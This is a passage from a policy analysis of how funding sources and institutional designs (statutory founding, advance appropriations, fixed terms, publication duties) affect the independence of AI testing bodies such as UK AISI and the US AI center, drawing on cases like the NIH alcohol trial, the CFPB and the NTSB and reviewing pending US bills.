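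The dispute later became more partisan. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting President Biden's AI order (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND gave initial recommendations on some provisions. RAND's experience shows how foundation money can hurt an institute politically even if the institute never received any of it, because opponents can attack the institute through its partners.

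### A foundation between donors and scientists

A bipartisan bill introduced in 2024, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, would have created a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology to raise private money for NIST's work. Congress did not pass it before the term ended in January 2025.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already had such a foundation when alcohol companies agreed to finance a trial of moderate drinking. Researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 or older, at high risk of heart disease, either to have one drink a day or to abstain. They would follow the participants for about six years on average and compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the two groups.

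The trial was expected to cost about $100 million. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged $67.7 million of that through the foundation, and NIH's alcohol research institute expected to pay $20 million. On paper, the foundation kept the companies away from the scientists, and the companies had no right to design the study.

In March 2018, a month after recruitment began, The New York Times reported that institute officials and scientists had solicited the money from the alcohol industry years earlier. NIH stopped enrollment in May and asked a group that advised its director to investigate. It ended the trial on 15 June, a week after Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its support. By then 105 people had enrolled and the institute had spent about $4 million.

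The investigators found that institute staff and outside researchers, including the trial's future lead scientist, had discussed the trial with the industry before the foundation became formally involved. These discussions appeared intended to persuade companies to pay for the trial, although NIH policy barred staff from soliciting donations. Some staff hid the contacts from colleagues and the foundation. They had also helped the lead scientist before NIH opened the grant competition, which gave him an advantage over any rival.

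The investigators also concluded that the contacts with industry had apparently biased the case for the trial toward showing a health benefit. The trial was too small and too short to measure harms such as cancer reliably, so it could have found fewer heart attacks among drinkers while missing those harms. The lead scientist defended the study's integrity. NIH ended the trial before it produced results, so the evidence of bias concerns its question and design.

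The foundation failed as a safeguard because it controlled the money but not the conversations that came before it. An AI program with the same structure would need to record contacts with companies from the first discussion of a research topic, not just after they sign a donation. The size of the donation also mattered, because the trial could not have happened without the alcohol companies, so everyone who wanted it had a reason to please them.

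### Paying for research and paying for tests

The alcohol companies were paying for a study of their own product. The AI equivalent would be OpenAI paying UK AISI's red team to test its next model, then deciding how large the next payment should be. Testers would have a direct reason to avoid an embarrassing result, even if nobody asked them to.

The Alignment Project is less directly connected to its funders' products. One grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Another pays Stanford researchers to make the training of models more predictable. These projects could help or embarrass AI companies in general, but they don't determine whether a particular OpenAI or Anthropic model passes a test.

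Funders can still affect such research by choosing the questions. A company might prefer work that makes its models easier to control over work that supports stricter regulation, even if every project it backs is sound. OpenAI reasonably argues for funding outside teams anyway, so that they can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans in case today's main methods stop working. An open competition with independent reviewers is more likely to support such ideas than a company choosing the teams itself.

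Research grants can also produce methods for later tests. One of the Canadian projects will estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare to appear in ordinary testing. If evaluators adopt its method, a basic research grant will have influenced how they judge commercial models. UK AISI could reduce the risk of such influence by having people with no role in fundraising choose its testing methods.

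Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's money did not lead UK AISI to treat the company more gently. After OpenAI joined the project, UK AISI continued to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's models, both in front of a reporter and in tests that the company credited in its GPT 5.6 system card. These cases can't show whether staff softened other findings.

Companies probably have more influence over UK AISI through access to their models than through their grants. If OpenAI withdrew its £5.6 million, the project would lose the equivalent of about a dozen grants. But the institute could no longer do some of its most important tests if OpenAI stopped sharing unreleased models, and a company can apply that pressure without giving any money.

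### Does outside money protect a budget?

Outside money protects research grants better than it protects testing. Suppose ministers cut UK AISI's £60 million annual budget by a fifth. The £12 million loss would equal all the new money added to the Alignment Project in February 2026, but UK AISI could not use that money to pay its testers, because the funders gave it for outside research. At most, the institute could stop spending its own money on grants and leave those to the coalition.

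Powerful funders may also speak up for an institute when its budget is at risk. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed Congress to fund the US AISI and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. They did so without co-funding it, so companies can be useful allies without being donors. But their support also lets critics portray the institute as a service for large companies.

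The opposite danger is that legislators spend less because companies and foundations are contributing. Britain has shown little sign of this so far. The government decided on its planned cut to UK AISI's budget in June 2025, before it launched the Alignment Project, and it added money eight months after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. The AI security incidents of 2026 probably influenced that increase far more than the coalition did, so a year with fewer incidents would be a better test.

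The US center would be more exposed than UK AISI because its budget is much smaller. If a company gave it $5 million a year on top of its $10 million, that company would supply a third of its money. Appropriators who already write "up to $10,000,000" could treat the gift as a reason to provide less, and if the donor then stopped giving, the center would have to persuade Congress to restore the difference. OpenAI's total contribution to UK AISI equals about 9% of the institute's budget for one year, and the institute doesn't use it to pay staff.

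Voluntary donors can also withdraw when a program becomes controversial, as Anheuser-Busch InBev did with the alcohol trial. A company could likewise withdraw after its model failed a test, but it could not legally refuse to pay a compulsory fee. Having many funders makes each departure less damaging, but it doesn't help much if they are all in the same industry and lose money in the same downturn.

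## Institutional designs meant to protect testing bodies

A testing institute can have its funding cut or delayed, lose its director or have a report withheld. Governments have tried to protect other expert bodies from the same threats, with mixed results. Each of the main designs has failed somewhere, usually because politicians found a way around it.

The best-known checklist comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. In 2014 its members adopted non-binding principles for independent fiscal institutions, which check whether a government's budget forecasts are realistic. Like testing institutes, these bodies are small and depend on money from governments they may embarrass. The principles call for leaders chosen on merit, set terms with clear grounds for dismissal, a budget that matches the body's tasks, and free publication of its reports. They also list multi-year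 funding as a possible further protection from political pressure.

### Founding by statute

If a law creates a body and lists its tasks, ministers cannot abolish it or rewrite its mandate by announcement. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents, lacked this protection because President Biden had created it by executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks.

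House Republicans proposed a similar board in November 2026, this time to be set up by law. ExecutiveGov reported that the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major incidents and suggest how to prevent them. The board would have no regulatory power and would need a majority vote to open an investigation.

Founding a public body in statute mainly delays its abolition. The British government announced in August 2010 that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. Ministers needed a new law to do it, and the commission did not close until March 2015. Public Health England, which had no founding statute of its own, closed little more than a year after ministers announced its end in 2020. But the Audit Commission lost its audit work to private firms years before it closed.

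A government can also stop a statutory body from functioning without repealing the law that created it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US surveillance programs. That left one member on a board of five, too few for a quorum.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

Multi-year funding helps with late budgets more than with cuts. Under a 2009 law, Congress appropriates most veterans' medical funding a year ahead, so veterans' hospitals stay open during shutdowns. The US center already draws on an account that doesn't expire, but NIST still sent most of its staff home in 2025. An advance appropriation for the center alone would solve that problem. At the current funding rate, Congress would have to provide an extra $10 million once to get a year ahead, and the usual amount after that.

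Public broadcasting shows the weakness of advance funding. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to keep politicians away from its programs. The rescission law of July 2025 canceled about $1.1 billion already provided for 2026 and 2027, and the corporation announced the following month that it would close. Advance funding had protected it from delays for decades, but a majority in Congress could still cancel the money.

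### Funding outside annual appropriations

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 and kept its budget out of the yearly appropriations process. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs and requests that sum from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which must transfer the money up to a cap. The law originally set the cap at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

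Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under "Appropriations made by Law". The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law authorizing spending from a specified source for designated purposes. Congress could therefore fund a testing center in the same way, if it could agree on a source.

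The bureau's opponents in the administration and Congress then moved to limit its funding. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. In July Congress lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%, cutting the maximum from about $823 million to about $446 million. That autumn the administration argued in court that the Federal Reserve could not pay the bureau while the Federal Reserve was running losses. A judge disagreed in December, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

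The CFPB's drafters worried about a hostile Congress but did not plan for a director who opposed the bureau's work. A testing center whose head had the same right to request money without an annual congressional vote would be protected only if that person chose to use it. Fees or levies on AI developers would also avoid the annual vote, but they would make the center's income depend on the companies it tests.

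### Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents, has five members with five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, without citing any of these grounds, and Brown sued.

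The Supreme Court has been narrowing protections against removal for years. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it allowed Congress to restrict the removal of members of a commission. In *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to extend that rule to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with a single powerful head. In 2025, emergency orders let President Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued. One was Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, whose case the Court took up to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. After those orders, Congress could no longer count on a removal clause to protect any official with substantial executive power.

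The director of the US center has very little regulatory power, which may make it easier for Congress to protect the director from dismissal. The Supreme Court has long let Congress limit the dismissal of some lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, and *Seila Law* left this protection in place for those with narrow duties and no authority over policy. A director who only tests models and reports the results might qualify, but one who can license or block models probably would not. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the center that power and giving its director secure tenure.

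Weaker limits have failed too. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a department from within. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts, has a stronger version of this protection. The chancellor appoints its three leaders for five-year terms, but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss any of them. No chancellor has tried to dismiss one, so nobody knows how the committee would respond if the chancellor's own party held a majority on it.

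### A budget request that goes straight to the legislature

Most US agencies send their budget requests to the White House, and Congress sees only what the president approves. The National Transportation Safety Board must send Congress a copy of its request at the same time, and no other official may demand to review it first. Members can then see whether the White House cut the request. In Britain, the budget of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, is examined by a commission of MPs instead of the Treasury.

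This design helps against a cut that begins inside the executive branch only by making it visible to Congress, which can still ignore the request or vote on it late. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the NTSB furloughed most of its staff and could not send investigators to some accidents.

For the US center, the main benefit would be information. In June, Representative Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment for lack of an estimate. An estimate from the center itself, with the reasoning behind it, would have given the House Science Committee a basis for considering the amendment.

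### A legal duty to publish

The US National Transportation Safety Board must report publicly on the accidents it investigates, and the transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations within 90 days. Officials therefore cannot keep a finding from the public by declining to approve it, though they can still reject the recommendations.

The law required the OBR to produce two forecasts a year but let the chancellor control the timing, so a chancellor could announce major measures without one. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs jumped, and he lost his job within weeks. Under a 2024 law, the OBR must now publish its own assessment if the government announces measures worth at least 1% of national income without first requesting one.

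Some governments miss reporting deadlines set by law. A 1990 US law requires a national assessment of climate change at least every four years. The George W. Bush administration published one late, in 2008, after a judge ordered it to. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the hundreds of scientists writing the next edition. Courts can order officials to release a finished report far more easily than they can ensure its quality.

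Model tests need a shorter deadline than climate reports. A law could require the center to list each model within a few weeks of testing it and to publish a summary of the results later, with dangerous details removed. If security officials withheld some summaries, outsiders could still see from the list which ones were missing.

### A home outside the department

Legislatures can employ their own experts. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term that the president cannot cut short. A testing body there would be safe from the White House but not from Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a congressional tester could publish a warning about a model but not order a company to withdraw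 it.

National laboratories offer better equipment and more flexible employment. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, and their staff are not federal employees, so federal hiring freezes and pay scales don't apply to them directly. A laboratory can often work through a short shutdown on money it has already received. The department still decides which projects to pay for.

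Contractors also depend on renewals. The nonprofit MITRE runs the public catalog of software vulnerabilities that security teams around the world use. In April 2025 it warned that its federal contract would expire the next day, and the government extended the contract at the last moment.

Britain often uses arm's-length bodies, which have their own boards but rely on a department for money. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is even further from government because it is a charity. This legal separation did little to protect it when the government, its largest funder, wanted it to change. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defense and national security, suggested that it needed new leaders and warned that its funding could be reviewed. Its chief executive announced her departure two months later.

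### The bills for the US center

Members of Congress have written several bills that would establish the center by statute or create a new regulator alongside it, but none had become law by early December 2026. A dash in the table means that published summaries give no detail on that point.

| Bill | Status | Money authorized | Home | Head | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by House committee, June 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | NIST | Commerce secretary appoints | Center may publish |
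| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027–29 | Commerce, outside NIST | Commerce secretary appoints | Duties on developers |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Introduced in Senate, February 2026 | — | NIST | Commerce secretary appoints | — |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in House, July 2026; under revision | None in July text | New office in Commerce | Commerce secretary appoints | Duties on developers |
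| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Introduced in House, 2026 | $10 million for 2027 | NIST | NIST director or designee | No duty; integrity rules |

H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. It would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give it a list of duties that a later commerce secretary could not delete. The center has a small part in decisions about dangerous models, so the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

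The bill does much less to protect the director. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would choose someone with suitable experience. The bill sets no fixed term, requires no Senate vote and does not limit dismissal, so the White House could remove the next director as quickly as it removed Collin Burns.

The director would decide whether to publish. That is slightly better than the present arrangement, because the law would name who decides, but a director who can lose the job at any time has little reason to defy a request for silence. The text also bars the center from publishing any information a company has provided, unless the company agrees. The center's own test scores may fall outside that rule, since the company did not supply them, but a cautious lawyer could argue the opposite if the company had supplied the model.

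The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte proposed lifting the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment as well. Representative Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment on loan repayment, which would matter to a center that owes money to the Technology Modernization Fund. The committee added work on standards for AI agents and on the automation of AI research.

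The section creating the center would expire five years after enactment, so the bill would not make the center permanent. If the bill became law in January 2027, the center's legal basis would end in January 2032, about eight months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

The Great American AI Act would go further, moving the center out of NIST and putting it in charge of licensing the independent organizations that audit developers, a role that LawAI, a legal research organization, calls quasi-regulatory. The $100 million a year would run from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce secretary would still appoint the director, under text the draft takes from the Senate's bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

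The 269-page draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any that fail to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will expire.

The Future of AI Innovation Act has two sponsors from each party. It would put the center into law, expand hiring powers for technical experts, create prize competitions and require science agencies to release at least 20 datasets, MeriTalk reported. A Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it went no further. Putting the center into law has therefore had support from both parties for more than two years, but neither has considered it urgent enough to give it floor time.

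**The FRONTIER Act** would regulate developers and does not mention the center. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write three sets of rules within 180 days, license auditors and receive incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a final one. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and redacted audits.

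A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the July text creates the under secretary's post in a single line of the definitions and authorizes no money or special hiring powers. The secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December.

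Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House, 2026) would provide the least money but has the only safeguard aimed at tampering with results. It would bind the center to federal scientific-integrity policies and require anonymous channels for staff, outside researchers and members of the public to report violations. It would also make the head of NIST, or a designee, the center's director, which would avoid a vacancy but make a part-time director more likely.

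Two newer proposals would give government far more power over models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the center limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest current bill but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

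None of the five bills in the table would give the head of the center a fixed term or require the center to publish its test results. The bills mainly aim to keep the center in existence, though abolition is the threat it has faced least. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has called putting the center into law an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported.

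### Why authorized money may never arrive

Appropriators can give a program less than its authorization, or nothing. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Congress can also fund a program that has no current authorization. In the same year, it gave more than $500 billion to programs whose authorizations had expired, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The center has received money since 2024 without an authorization.

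Appropriators work within a total for each bill, so any money for the center has to come from something else. The House committee's bill for 2027 leaves about $725 million for NIST's research after earmarks. An appropriation of $20 million would take less than 3% of that, while $100 million would take almost 14%. Moving the center out of NIST would protect the laboratories' funding, but the center would still compete for money with the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and NASA, which are funded by the same bill.

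The authorized figure is still useful because supporters can quote it in budget negotiations, and a high number makes "up to $10,000,000" look inadequate. Roll Call reported that committee chairman Brian Babin told the June meeting he supported more than $20 million but wanted to avoid an amount that could "undermine future progress on the bill".

### Moving the center

Some lawmakers have considered housing the center in the Department of Energy, the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) or the State Department, Transformer reported. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, while the Pentagon has more expertise in military uses and the State Department in diplomacy. Each would bring its own priorities, and a center inside the Pentagon would probably publish less than it does now.

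H.R. 9363 would leave the center in its current place within the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary "may" study whether to make it a separate agency within the department, so a secretary who preferred the current arrangement could choose not to do the study.

If the center became an agency separate from NIST, it would have its own line in the budget. The administration could no longer shrink it by moving money between NIST's laboratories, and withholding its appropriation would clearly raise an impoundment issue. But an opponent could find and strike a separate line more easily than a share of a large account. The center would also have to build its own personnel and contracting offices, and it would no longer be part of an agency with a long tradition of publishing measurements. The move therefore makes more sense if the center's budget is $100 million a year than if it is $10 million.

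### A statutory footing for the British institute

In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body. He presented the second change as a way to make the institute independent. The government postponed the law and has since moved the institute closer to the center of government.

Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has twice introduced a bill that would create a new AI Authority to coordinate regulators. The bill would leave UK AISI's status largely unresolved. Bills from individual members seldom pass without government support.

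Kyle promised the institute a legal right to test models and independence from ministers, which Parliament could grant separately. The right to test would end the institute's dependence on companies' goodwill, while independence would affect appointments and publication. The OBR is a tested model for independence, because its leaders' appointments need parliamentary consent and it must publish at set times. Neither change would guarantee funding, because a department would still set the grant and a government with a majority could repeal the law.

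An independent institute outside the Cabinet Office might lose some of its access to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies. Parliament could avoid this by leaving the institute in the Cabinet Office and writing into law only its tasks, its right to publish and the procedure for appointing its head.

### Which design answers which threat?

| Design | A cut | A late budget | A dismissed director | A withheld report | Example of failure |
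|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding by statute | Little | No | No | No | US privacy board left without a quorum |
| Multi-year or advance money | Partly | Yes | No | No | Public broadcasting lost $1.1 billion |
| Funding outside appropriations | Partly | Yes | No | No | CFPB's acting director requested nothing |
| Fixed term, limits on dismissal | No | No | Partly | Indirectly | NTSB vice-chair dismissed |
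| Direct budget request | Exposes it | No | No | No | NTSB closed most work in 2018–19 |
| Legal duty to publish | No | No | No | Yes, if a court can enforce it | Climate assessment's authors dismissed |
| Home in the legislature | Only from the executive | No | Only by the executive | Only by the executive | Office of Technology Assessment closed |
| National laboratory or arm's-length body | Little | Partly | Partly | Little | Alan Turing Institute redirected |

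The designs work better in combination because each leaves a different gap. An advance appropriation with a minimum amount would protect the US center from shutdowns and quiet reallocation of its funds, and a publication deadline would prevent most withholding of reports. Congress could add both without changing the president's removal power. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so they would still need a few Republican votes. They would also need the president's signature.

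### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

Unlike a president or a government, a technical director with a fixed term and guaranteed funding cannot be removed by voters, even if the director spends years on risks that the public considers minor or becomes too close to the companies under test. Insulation can also protect one party's choices from the next election. After Hungary's government dismantled the country's original Fiscal Council, it gave the replacement a veto over the national budget and filled it with officials on terms of six to twelve years, so a later government with different priorities would have needed their consent to pass a budget.

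That example concerns a body with the power to make decisions, whereas the NTSB cannot ground an aircraft and the OBR cannot block a tax cut. Both publish findings and leave the decisions to people whom voters can replace. Protecting a testing body's findings in this way adds to democratic control, because legislators can question a minister about a result only if they have seen it.

Elected officials can also keep control over the choice of subjects. A president can instruct the center, publicly and in writing, to concentrate on Chinese models, and a law can still require the center to publish whatever it finds. Legislators also have ways to correct a protected body that does poor work. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report on the center's budget and goals, and its five-year expiry date would force Congress to review the center. The OECD principles recommend evaluation by outside experts.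 People in protected posts also remain responsible for their work. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after his office accidentally made its forecast available online before the chancellor delivered her Budget.

These replies are much weaker if testers also regulate. The SAFE AI Act would let the center limit how fast a company may develop its models. Setting such limits means weighing safety against growth and competition with China, and elected officials should answer for that choice. Congress could separate the two jobs by protecting the people who test models and leaving it to the commerce secretary to issue orders. The secretary would then have to explain publicly why he had acted on a published result or ignored it.
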